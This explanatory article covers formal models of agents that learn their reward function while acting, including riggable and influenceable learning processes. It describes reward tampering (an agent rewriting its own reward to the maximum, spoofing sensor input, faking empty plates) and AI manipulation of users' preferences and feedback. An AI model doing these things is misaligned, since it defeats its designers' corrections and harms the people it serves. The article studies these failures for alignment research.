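# Agents that learn their reward function while acting: formal models, incentives and pitfalls

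## What does it mean for an agent to learn its reward function while it acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number set by a rule called the reward function. In the textbook setting, the designers write that rule before training begins, and it stays the same. The problem is harder when the system has to learn the rule while acting on its best guess. Its actions then affect both the reward it earns and the evidence it gets about the rule. They may even change what the people it serves want.

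Suppose the agent is a program that orders dinner every evening for a woman called Alice. This case extends an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The agent's actions are the things it can do, such as ordering a curry, ordering pasta or asking Alice a question. Its observations are the information it receives after acting, such as her answer or the sight of a half-eaten plate. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a complete history covers the whole period of service. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history. A crude policy would be to repeat any dish Alice finished.

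The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including Alice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the probability of each possible observation, given the history and the agent's next action. The agent may not know which environment it is in. For example, it may not know whether Alice likes spicy food and will probably finish a curry, or dislikes it and probably won't.

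Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options by expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a curry is worth 10 points if Alice likes spicy food and 2 if she doesn't, and both are equally likely. The curry's expected reward is 6. If pasta is worth 7 either way, pasta is the better order, at least for a single evening.

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If eating a curry yesterday makes Alice less likely to eat one tonight, then tonight's state has to include the fact that she ate one yesterday. The standard definition assumes a single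 reward function that applies throughout, which causes trouble when the agent learns its reward function while it acts.

### Why designers have rewards learned

Armstrong and colleagues compare writing a reward function to designing the scoring rules of a game. Designers start with a simple rule that seems to reward the right behavior, train the agent, discover that it has found an easy but unintended way to score, and patch the rule. Specialists commonly work this way too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study of published driving systems, drew on correspondence with researchers about how they had designed their reward functions. Eight sets of authors described their process, and all had adjusted the function by hand until the car drove acceptably.

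Such patching only covers the situations that the designer thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a hand-written reward function may produce the right behaviour in those situations and the wrong behaviour in others, such as on a type of terrain the designer didn't anticipate. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

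Automating the patching has not removed the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the code based on the results. The trained policies were scored with the benchmarks' own reward functions. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the study. But the authors also scripted two policies by hand that earned comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's walking and crawling rewards clearly do not require anything like normal walking or crawling. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm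 with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The alternative is to have the agent infer the reward function from people's actions, their preferences between two results, or their corrections. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify and notes that people often cannot put their own preferences into words. For example, Alice may be unable to say what makes a good dinner but still find it easy to choose between two.

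### Learning first, or learning while acting

The agent needs a way to turn whatever evidence it gets into a revised belief, and formal work mostly uses Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by how likely that hypothesis made the new observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose Alice finishes a curry 90% of the time if she likes spicy food and 30% of the time if she doesn't, and the agent's prior is one half for each. If she finishes the curry, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the probability that she likes spicy food rises to 75%. The expected reward of another curry rises from 6 to 8, which is now higher than that of pasta.

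In a two-stage design, the system finishes learning the reward function before it starts optimising. Lambert describes the standard RLHF recipe this way: developers collect people's comparisons between answers, use them to train a reward model (a network that scores answers), and then train the chatbot to score highly. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes the same two stages in earlier work on automating decisions for people, and notes that the questions people are asked in the first stage don't take into account what the second will need.

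Ordering curry on the first night is the worse choice for that night, but it raises the expected total for the week. An assistant that plays safe with pasta every night earns 49 points over the week. One that orders curry first and then chooses according to what Alice leaves on her plate can expect 51.6. An agent that learns while acting can decide which experiments are worth a worse expected result in the short term, and it can keep correcting itself long after a questionnaire would have ended.

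The drawback of learning while acting is that Alice's feedback becomes part of the problem the agent is solving. In the two-stage design, she has given her answers before optimisation begins, so the assistant can later influence Alice but not the reward function learned from those answers. In a continuing interaction, the agent's behaviour partly determines her next answer, which partly determines what the agent will be rewarded for. Armstrong and colleagues describe the feedback as having become an optimisation target. A dinner service that learns its goal from Alice's replies could gain by asking leading questions, if the resulting goal is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues also mention a starker case, in which an algorithm indirectly earns reward when a user types in the correct password. The algorithm is supposed to ask for the password, but it has an incentive to reveal it to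 the user.

Some real systems fit both descriptions. A company might train a reward model, deploy the assistant, gather ratings from its users and train again every month. Each round has two stages, but across rounds the assistant's behaviour affects its own future reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model the case where learning continues while the agent acts. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but leave the details open.

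### What can change when "the reward changes"

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Several things could explain this, and they call for different responses.

Alice's preferences may have been the same all along, with the assistant misjudging them. Perhaps she only ever meant weekdays. Then only the assistant's belief about a fixed reward function changes, and Bayesian updating is the right tool. The request is evidence, and more evidence should bring the assistant closer to the truth.

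The change may instead be in the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which designers or users want optimised, from the implemented reward function, which actually produces the agent's reward at a given time and is typically a computer program. If the dinner company sends an update that deducts points for delivery costs, the implemented function changes even though Alice's tastes have not. People may make such a change for good reasons, such as correcting a mistake. The agent may also be able to make it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which sets its reward permanently to the maximum. They cite a real parallel in rats, which kept pressing a button that activated an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat and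 sleep.

A learned reward model is both an estimate of what people want and the program that computes the agent's reward, so it can be hard to separate the agent's beliefs from the mechanism that rewards it. New training data always change the program, but they improve the estimate only if they contain information about what people want. Ratings that the agent has persuaded people to give may contain very little of it.

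The remaining possibility is that Alice has changed. She used to want to be held to her diet, and now she doesn't. Better inference can't settle what the agent should do, because her earlier and current reward functions conflict.

Preferences can change without the agent causing it, which is called preference drift. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in circumstances among the causes. Some models allow for this drift. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who act together over many rounds for a shared reward, and allows the person's preference to differ between rounds.

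*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable people's moral preferences are over several days. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session in shuffled form. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time on average, even though no AI system was steering them, and they did so more often when the choice was hard. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations over the sessions, which suggests a change in how they decided, while others seemed simply to answer inconsistently. An agent that learns from such answers needs to distinguish these cases, or it will either mistake noise for new preferences or miss real changes of mind.

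Preferences can also change because of what the agent does. In a second version of Alice's story, the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her, and she eats badly and is content. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if people form their preferences partly through interaction with a system, the system helps to produce the signals that its designers optimise it on.

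Separating drift from influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use how the person's reward function would have evolved under an inaction policy, in which the agent always does nothing. An agent influences the person if its policy changes the probability, relative to this baseline, of any path the reward function could take over time. The definition applies whether or not the influence is good. Teaching someone to enjoy cooking counts, and so does keeping Alice on salads when she would otherwise have lost interest in them. Applying the definition also requires specifying what "doing nothing" means for a given system, which Carroll and colleagues admit is difficult in practice.

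### Changing the rule, or changing what the rule measures

Most of what an agent does to earn reward does not change its reward function. For example, a robot's reward might be the number of smiles its camera detects. If it tells a good joke, it changes the world by making people smile, and the same reward function returns a higher number. If it edits its own program so that frowns count as smiles, it changes the reward function itself.

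If the agent holds a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera, the rule still counts smiles, but its input is false. Everitt and colleagues treat this as tampering with the input to the reward function, and distinguish it from tampering with the function itself because the remedies differ. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

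An agent can also collect undeserved reward when the rule and its inputs are both intact. If the dinner service earns points for empty plates, it could scrape Alice's leftovers into the bin. The camera would correctly report an empty plate, so the fault is in what the designers chose to reward.

These distinctions depend partly on how the modeller describes the situation. Everitt and colleagues note that a standard MDP alone is not enough to identify tampering with the reward function, because the modeller must first specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and under what conditions the designers meant it to operate. The difficulty is greater when the reward function is a person's. If a model treats Alice's mood as a fact about the world, cheering her up is ordinary service. Carroll and colleagues instead include emotions in a person's cognitive state, which determines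 how she evaluates events. On that description, cheering Alice up may change her reward function.

### Reading a causal graph

Causal graphs can make such choices explicit. Each node represents a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second. Following the arrows forward from an action shows what it might affect.

In a diagram of the dinner service, arrows run from the order to the meal, and from the meal to both the state of the plate and the reward. Arrows also run from Alice's taste to the plate, because her taste affects how much she eats, and to the reward, because it determines what the meal is worth. If no chain of arrows leads from the order to her taste, the assistant can learn about her taste from the plate but cannot change it. Adding an arrow from the meal to her taste makes influence possible. The absence of a path is more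 informative than its presence, because it rules out an effect. When a path exists, the actual probabilities could still make the effect zero.

Armstrong and colleagues use two graphs of this kind to distinguish determining a reward function from discovering one. In the first, arrows run from the agent's policy to its history and from the history to the reward function, so the agent's actions can help determine what it is rewarded for. In the second, the reward function depends only on the environment. The agent's history still carries information about the reward function, but no path leads to it from the policy.

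## How are the environment and the uncertainty about the reward written down?

Causal graphs leave out the probabilities and the sizes of the rewards, which are both needed to predict what an agent will do. Four formal models include them. These models differ in what the agent is uncertain about, what can change while it acts, and who can change it.

### Weighing reward functions by the evidence

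Dewey (2011) proposed an early version in *Learning What to Value*. He objected that an agent based on reinforcement learning aims to maximise its expected reward, which is not what people want from it. His alternative, the value learner, starts out not knowing what it should maximise. Its designers only have to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, much as a reward function does), rather than write down the function itself. A comment in *value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes the agent as having a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating that distribution from the history.

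To compare actions, the agent scores each history an action could lead to under every utility function, weights each score by that function's probability given the history, and adds up the weighted scores. It then averages these sums over the histories according to how likely they are. The weights on the utility functions come from the evidence the agent would have by the end, not the evidence it has now. A dinner service built this way would judge the plan "ask Alice, then order what she names" by what it would know after her answer, so it could see in advance that asking is useful.

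The agent also partly controls which evidence it receives. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compared agents that learn values during development to children learning theirs. He established when some types of agent have a motive to end up with one set of values rather than another, which is the problem the title refers to.

Five years later, Armstrong and colleagues generalized the idea as the history-based model. An interaction lasts a fixed number of steps, with a finite set of possible actions and observations at each. They write μ for an environment and ξ for the agent's prior over the environments it might be in.

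A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. Textbook reward functions usually give a reward at every step instead. Armstrong and colleagues use complete histories because this makes their results easier to see, but they note that the results also hold for per-step rewards.

The model adds a reward-learning process, written ρ, which gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R given the complete history h. These probabilities define the process completely, so the definition is the same whether the agent arrived at them by asking questions, watching people or reading a message. Armstrong and colleagues argue that anything one would informally call a process for learning a reward function must at least produce such probabilities.

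The agent knows ρ from the start. It is unsure what it will observe, but it knows what it would conclude from any complete history. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σᵣ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where Σₕ means adding up over all complete histories and Σᵣ means adding up over all reward functions. The second sum is the average score of one history under the reward functions it might lead to. The first sum averages those scores over the histories that the policy might produce.

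The reward function the agent has learned by the end scores the whole history, including what the agent did before it learned anything. If a dinner service orders curry for Alice six nights in a row and finds out on the seventh that she dislikes spicy food, all six curries get a low score.

### A child asks a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the model with a child hesitating between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The child can ask either its mother or its father. That parent answers "banker" or "doctor", the child adopts the matching reward function with certainty, and the interaction ends.

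There are two actions and two possible answers, so there are four complete histories. In the example, reward is easier to get as a banker than as a doctor, so the banker function gives 10 to every history and the doctor function gives 1. There are also four candidate environments, one for each combination of answers the parents might give: both would say "banker", both would say "doctor", or they would disagree in one of two ways.

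Suppose the child thinks there is an 80% chance that its mother would say "banker" and a 30% chance that its father would. Asking the mother has a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Asking the father has a value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The child therefore asks its mother.

The parent's answer fixes the reward function, and the model includes nothing about which career would suit the child or which parent is the better judge. With these probabilities the process is riggable, because the child's choice of parent changes the expected reward function.

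The history-based model is so general that it represents all three kinds of change in Alice's story in the same way. P(R | h, ρ) might be the child's degree of belief about which career is right for it, the chance that a mechanism installs one goal rather than another, or the chance that the conversation changes what the child wants.

### A fixed reward function that the agent cannot see

In the hidden-parameter model, only the agent's belief about the reward function changes. A parameter θ determines the reward function, so the reward in state s is R(s; θ). The value of θ is set before the agent's first action and never changes, and the agent has a prior over its possible values.

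Everitt and colleagues obtain this model by adding θ to an ordinary MDP. In an ordinary MDP with a known reward function, the agent can choose well by looking only at the current state. When θ is hidden, earlier states, actions and rewards also matter because they carry information about θ.

If θ stands for what a person wants, the agent usually can't observe θ or the resulting rewards, so it has to rely on data from the person, such as answers, corrections or choices. To interpret the data, it needs a likelihood, meaning the probability of each piece of data for each possible θ. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn this likelihood from experience, because it never sees θ or the true rewards alongside the data. The designer therefore has to supply it. They call this type of agent a direct learning agent.

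The evidence can even be a reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that learns a utility function from the signal instead of trying to maximise the signal. The paper also restricted the agent's actions with a constraint defined in terms of the agent's beliefs.

To restate the career example in this form, we need a fact that the parents can be right or wrong about. Let θ be the career that would suit the child, either banking or medicine, each with probability one half. We also need a second step, in which the child takes up a career after asking a parent, because the parent's answer can now affect the child's reward only by helping it choose. The reward is 10 for choosing banking if θ is banking, 1 for choosing medicine if θ is medicine, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mother names θ correctly 95% of the time, whichever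 career it is.

Going straight into banking is worth 5 on average. If the child asks its mother and follows her advice, half the time she says "banker" and the child can expect 9.5, and half the time she says "doctor" and it can expect 0.95. Asking is therefore worth 5.225 on average, slightly more than not asking. The gain is small because a small chance of getting 10 can be worth more than a likely 1. The child should go into medicine only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that medicine is right. Asking a father who was right 90% of the time would not help, since the child would do better to choose banking whatever he said.

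If a mother says "banker" regardless of the truth, asking her is worth 10 in the history-based version, the most the child can get. In the hidden-parameter version, asking her is worth 5, the same as going straight into banking, because her answer contains no information. The hidden parameter therefore gives the child a reason to prefer a parent whose answer is informative over one whose answer is convenient.

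The calculation only works if the agent judges each possible future by the beliefs it would hold at the end of that future, as Dewey's value learner does. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers can easily get this wrong. One mistake is to have the agent judge every plan by its best estimate of the reward function from the data so far. A child that did this would value banking at 5 and medicine at 0.5 throughout. It would then value the plan of following its mother's advice at 2.75, so it would never ask her.

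Every hidden-parameter model also defines a learning process in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, because Bayes' rule gives a probability for each θ, and therefore for each reward function, given a complete history. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if its probabilities come from facts about the environment in this way. Their definition is more general, since it also allows the environment to determine only the probabilities of the reward functions. Not every learning process comes from a hidden-parameter model, because the probabilities in a history-based model need not come from any underlying fact.

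An assistance game keeps the hidden parameter θ and adds a second decision-maker, a human who knows its value. The human and the agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, and the agent learns about θ by watching what the human does. Researchers introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Everitt and colleagues count as a form of direct learning.

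In this game, the likelihood can come from a model of how the human acts. The designer assumes that the human pursues the shared reward roughly rationally, and works out how probable each of the human's actions would be for each θ. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people sometimes choose worse actions, but the probability of choosing an action falls exponentially as its value decreases.

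In the assistance-game version of the career example, the mother knows which career would suit the child and wants the child to end up in it. She chooses her answer with the child's next decision in mind, and the child has to interpret that answer by considering how she would behave for each career that might suit it. If she also knew that simply answering "doctor" wouldn't keep the child out of banking, she might try harder to convince it.

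Both hidden-parameter versions contain a fact that the parents can be right or wrong about, unlike the history-based version. But θ is fixed, so neither can represent a conversation that changes which career suits the child. An agent using either one would have to interpret any change in the child as evidence about which career had suited the child all along.

### A reward function installed in the agent

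Everitt and colleagues use a different model for changes to the program that computes the agent's reward. They call it an MDP with a modifiable implemented reward function. It has two kinds of reward parameter. One, written here as θ⋆, determines the intended reward function and stays fixed. The other, θₜ, determines the implemented reward function at step t and can change from step to step.

At step t the agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the current state. The designers intended the reward R(Sₜ; θ⋆) for that state. Summing each reward over time gives two totals, and a standard agent maximises the total it receives.

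The implemented parameter θₜ changes according to an update rule, P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, θ⋆, Sₜ, Aₜ), where θ⋆ is the intended parameter, Sₜ is the state of the world and Aₜ is the agent's action. The rule includes θ⋆ because a user who corrects the program is trying to bring θₜ closer to it. It includes Aₜ because the agent may be able to prompt, prevent or imitate a correction.

The same rule covers legitimate updates and tampering, so the model needs another element to separate them. Everitt and colleagues add a list of permitted combinations of state and action. If the agent stays within the list, the designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one eventually. The agent tampers with the implemented function if it influences that function by going outside the list.

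The main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. When the agent visits the square where the user stands, both numbers change to their intended values. The agent can also flip either number by standing on the square that represents it. The agent should neither avoid the user nor visit the squares that represent the numbers.

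In the career example, suppose the child works for two years and can ask one parent after the first year. The child starts with the goal of becoming a banker, although the intended career is medicine. A year in banking earns 10 under the banker function, a year in medicine earns 1 under the doctor function, and each earns nothing under the other function. If asked, the father will correct the child's goal, while the mother will confirm whatever goal the child has.

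| Plan | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, ask mother, bank | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Bank, ask father, hospital | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The modifiable-reward model can represent the child as having adopted the wrong goal, and asking its mother as a way to keep that goal. A history-based model has no intended reward function to compare with the one the child ends up with.

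The timing of the scoring also differs. When the child asks its father, its first year in banking still counts for 10, because the banker function was in force that year. In the history-based model, the doctor function would apply to both years, so the year in banking would count for 0.

The restatement requires the modeller to know more, because someone has to specify the intended career and which ways of asking are legitimate. If asking the mother is permitted, the child hasn't tampered with anything, even though every number in the table is the same. Because θ⋆ is fixed, the model also cannot represent parents or designers who change their minds about what they intend.

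### A reward function that belongs to a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues model the remaining case, where the person's own reward function changes. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, consists of

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of reward parameters, Θ, each of which represents a possible cognitive state of the person
- a set of actions, A
- a transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)
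- a reward function R_θ for each parameter θ in Θ.

The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and the next reward parameter. An action may therefore change the state, the reward parameter or both, and its effect on one can depend on the other. For example, a salad might make Alice healthier if she eats it, which depends on her current attitude to salads. The reward parameter can also drift when the agent does nothing.

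In a DR-MDP, each of the person's possible reward functions can evaluate any event. For example, the reward function Alice has before her diet can evaluate what she eats afterwards, and the one she has afterwards can evaluate what she ate before. The DR-MDP includes both reward functions, even though Alice never holds them at the same time.

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A DR-MDP has several reward functions that may favour different policies, so the modeller also has to specify an objective. Carroll and colleagues write it as a function U that assigns a number to each trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, reward parameters and actions. Choosing U means deciding which of the person's evaluations count, such as those they hold at the start, at the end or at each moment.

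In a DR-MDP version of the career example, the agent is a careers service that can send the child to either parent. The child initially wants to be a doctor. Its mother would persuade it to want to be a banker, while its father wouldn't change its ambition. The banker reward function assigns 10 to a career in banking and 0 to one in medicine, and the doctor reward function assigns 1 to medicine and 0 to banking. If the service sends the child to its mother, the result is worth 10 under the child's new reward function and 0 under its original one. The DR-MDP includes both values but has no rule for which one the service should maximise.

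Treating the person's θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that takes it into account, still requires the modeller to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of this proposal. In the first, what the person wants at each moment determines the reward at that moment. This is one of several possible objectives, and using this notation assumes it without argument. In the second, the modeller still has to decide how the reward should depend on θ.

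They also argue that the mathematics is not always enough to determine the choice. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she feels energetic. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards are identical in the two cases, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the formal structure cannot give both answers.

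One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description. They reply that designers will rarely be able to include everything that matters morally, and that asking people for rewards is unlikely to recover what they leave out. This seems right in practice, but it doesn't show that a full description would also leave the question open.

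Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in practical terms, as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce when applied to the person in their current cognitive state. With present methods, that includes more than preferences. If Alice has just eaten breakfast and turns down a second one, a crude method may record a change in her reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it would be better to model hunger and factual beliefs separately, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate them from preferences.

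In the career example, a DR-MDP may therefore not distinguish between a mother who informs the child and one who persuades it. The child's evaluation of medicine falls if she points out that the child faints at the sight of blood, but it may fall just as much if she nags the child into giving in. To tell these cases apart, the modeller would have to represent the child's beliefs as part of the state instead of as part of θ.

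A DR-MDP also assumes that the agent knows what the person currently wants, whereas learning this is the main difficulty in the hidden-parameter model. Carroll and colleagues take the possible reward functions and the transition rule as given, and they let the agent's policy depend on the person's current θ. The agent may still be unsure how the person will change.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could get this information by grouping people who share a cognitive state, learning one reward function for each group, and estimating the transition rule from records of how people moved between states. This requires a large and varied population, observable cognitive states, and the assumption that people in the same cognitive state evaluate things and change in the same way. The closest existing work they know of is a 2022 study with simulated users, which inferred cognitive states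 from each user's history but assumed that the link between cognitive state and reward function was known.

### Folding a model into a single reward function

Once the modeller has decided what the agent should maximise, each of these models reduces to maximising one fixed reward function. In the history-based model, this follows from the value formula. For a given ρ, the inner sum, Σᵣ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), depends only on the history h. It assigns one number to each complete history, so it is itself a reward function. The optimal policy maximises this function's expected value.

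In the original career example, the collapsed function gives 10 to both histories in which a parent says "banker" and 1 to both histories in which a parent says "doctor". A child that maximised this function would behave exactly like the child that learns.

The other models collapse in much the same way. In the hidden-parameter model, the collapsed reward for a history is the average reward under the agent's beliefs after that history. In the modifiable-reward model, the modeller can include θₜ in the state, which makes the reward the agent receives an ordinary function of this larger state.

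Carroll and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DR-MDPs with any objective U. They construct an MDP in which each state contains the entire history so far. The agent gets no reward until the last step, when it receives the value of U for the complete trajectory. A policy is optimal in this MDP exactly when it is optimal for U in the original model. For some objectives, a smaller state is enough. For instance, if the person's preferences at each moment determine the reward at that moment, the state only needs to be extended with the current θ.

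The collapse makes standard algorithms applicable, but because each state contains a whole history, the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. With two actions and two possible observations, there are four histories after one step and more than a million after ten.

A bigger drawback is that the collapsed function no longer shows whether the agent learned anything. For example, another child might never have wondered about careers and simply like hearing the word "banker". Its reward function gives 10 to any history in which a parent says "banker" and 1 to any in which a parent says "doctor". It has had this reward function all along, so it isn't learning a goal and can't influence which goal it learns. Yet its reward function is identical to the collapsed function of the child who asks for advice, so the two children would make the same choices in every environment.

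The collapsed function does not depend on the prior either. If the child knows that its parents always agree, it learns something about the world by asking either of them. If it knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, yet the collapsed function is the same as in the first case.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the collapsed function whether a learning process is riggable. They therefore assess the learning process rather than the agent's reward function or behaviour.

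Designers need to know about this difference, even though it never shows up in behaviour, so that they can judge the behaviour and repair it. A child might seek out the parent most likely to say "banker". The child is working as intended if the designers wanted it to enjoy hearing that word. But if they wanted it to find out which career to pursue, the behaviour is a failure, and they need to change how the child learns from its parents' answers.

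The other models also lose information when collapsed. Once θₜ is part of the state, the model treats rewriting the reward function like any other way to reach a high-scoring state. Once a DR-MDP is converted to an MDP, the resulting reward reflects the chosen objective, and the evaluations it set aside have no effect. To ask whether the agent learned honestly, tampered with its program or changed someone's mind, we need the model from before the collapse.

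### The four models side by side

| Model | What the agent is unsure of | What can change | Who can change it | What the parent's answer does | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-based | Which environment it is in, and so what it will observe | The reward function that the history leads to | Possibly the agent, through its choice of actions | Fixes the child's reward function | Whether the answer was right |
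| Hidden-parameter, including assistance games | The fixed parameter θ | Only the agent's beliefs about θ | Nobody can change θ; new evidence changes the beliefs | Gives evidence about which career suits the child | Conversations that change what suits the child |
| Modifiable implemented reward function | The intended function and future updates | The implemented function | The user and the agent | Confirms or replaces the child's current goal | Changes in what the designers intend |
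| DR-MDP | How the world and the person will develop | The person's reward function | The agent, other influences, or the person without the agent's help | May change the child's ambition | Which ambition should count |

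## When can the agent's own actions steer what it learns?

In the history-based model, a child who finds out which career to pursue can look identical to a child who determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties of a learning process that help distinguish these cases. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes.

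### When the environment settles the reward function

The definition of "uninfluenceable" starts from a rule, written η, that gives the probability P(R | η, μ) of each reward function R in each environment μ. The agent can't apply this rule directly, because it sees only its history and may not know which environment it is in. But it can work out from its prior ξ and its history h how likely each environment is. Weighting the rule's probabilities by these beliefs gives

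P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where Σ_μ means adding up over all the environments the agent considers possible. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for a given prior if some rule η satisfies this equation for every reward function and every complete history.

The child who asks one parent about a career adopts whichever reward function the answer names, R_B for "banker" or R_D for "doctor". BD is the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and BB, DB and DD are defined in the same way. Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but not on what, so that BB and DD each have probability one half. Then a suitable rule exists, which assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. Either parent's answer tells the child which of the two environments it is in. If the answer is "banker", only BB remains possible, and the equation gives R_B with certainty,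 as the learning process does.

The forum post *uninfluenceable agents* gave an earlier version of this definition, which required the initial state of the world to determine the reward function. One commenter remarked that people optimistic about value learning would say "of course" to this requirement. But it is easy to violate by accident, as happens in the same child example once the parents might disagree.

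### Why no policy can shift the average

The definition of "unriggable" uses the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σᵣ P(R | h, ρ) · R

This average is itself a reward function. If R_B and R_D are equally likely, it is ½R_B + ½R_D, which gives every history in the career example a score of 5.5, halfway between 10 and 1.

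Suppose the agent is partway through an interaction, with history g so far. Many complete histories could extend g, and the agent's policy affects how likely each one is. A learning process is unriggable if, for every g the agent might reach, the average of e(h) over those complete histories is the same whichever policy the agent follows from there.

An uninfluenceable process always passes this test. To see why, take the average probability of one reward function R over the complete histories that might follow g, and replace P(R | h, ρ) with the formula from the definition:

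Σₕ P(h | g, π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ)
= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · [ Σₕ P(h | g, π, ξ) · P(μ | h, ξ) ]
= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | g, ξ)

The expression in square brackets is the average of the agent's future beliefs about the environment μ. By the laws of probability, this average equals the agent's present belief, P(μ | g, ξ), whatever the agent plans to do. The policy π therefore does not appear in the last line. The average probability of each reward function is the same under every policy, and so is the expected reward function.

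The dinner service example shows this in numbers. The service starts with a 50% belief that Alice likes spicy food. If it orders curry, there is a 60% chance that she will finish it, which raises the belief to 75%, and a 40% chance that she will leave some, which lowers it to 12.5%. The average is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. If it orders pasta, it learns nothing about spicy food and the belief stays at 50%. The service can choose how much it learns about whether Alice likes spicy food, but it can't choose an experiment that it expects to raise its belief that she does.

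Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale whatever action a the agent takes next:

e(g) = Σₒ P(o | g, a, ξ) · e(g, a, o)

where Σₒ means adding up over the observations o that might follow. An individual observation can change the expected reward function a great deal, but the possible changes cancel out on average.

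*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, calls this requirement the conservation of expected evidence. In its example, someone has tossed a coin, and the result decides which of two reward functions an AI system should have. If the system looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal chances. If it doesn't look, it continues to assign each a probability of one half. The expected reward function is the same either way, and only the system's uncertainty afterwards differs. But if the system can turn the coin to heads by hand, it can guarantee that it gets the heads function, which changes the expected reward function.

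When the agent can do this, the formula e(g) no longer has a single value, because the probability that the coin ends up heads depends on what the agent will do. In a riggable process, the expected reward function is therefore well defined for complete histories but not always for partial ones.

### When the parents might disagree

Now suppose the child considers all four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, equally likely. If it asks its mother, it ends up with R_B half the time and R_D half the time. The same is true if it asks its father or tosses a coin to decide whom to ask. Every policy gives the expected reward function ½R_B + ½R_D, so the process is unriggable.

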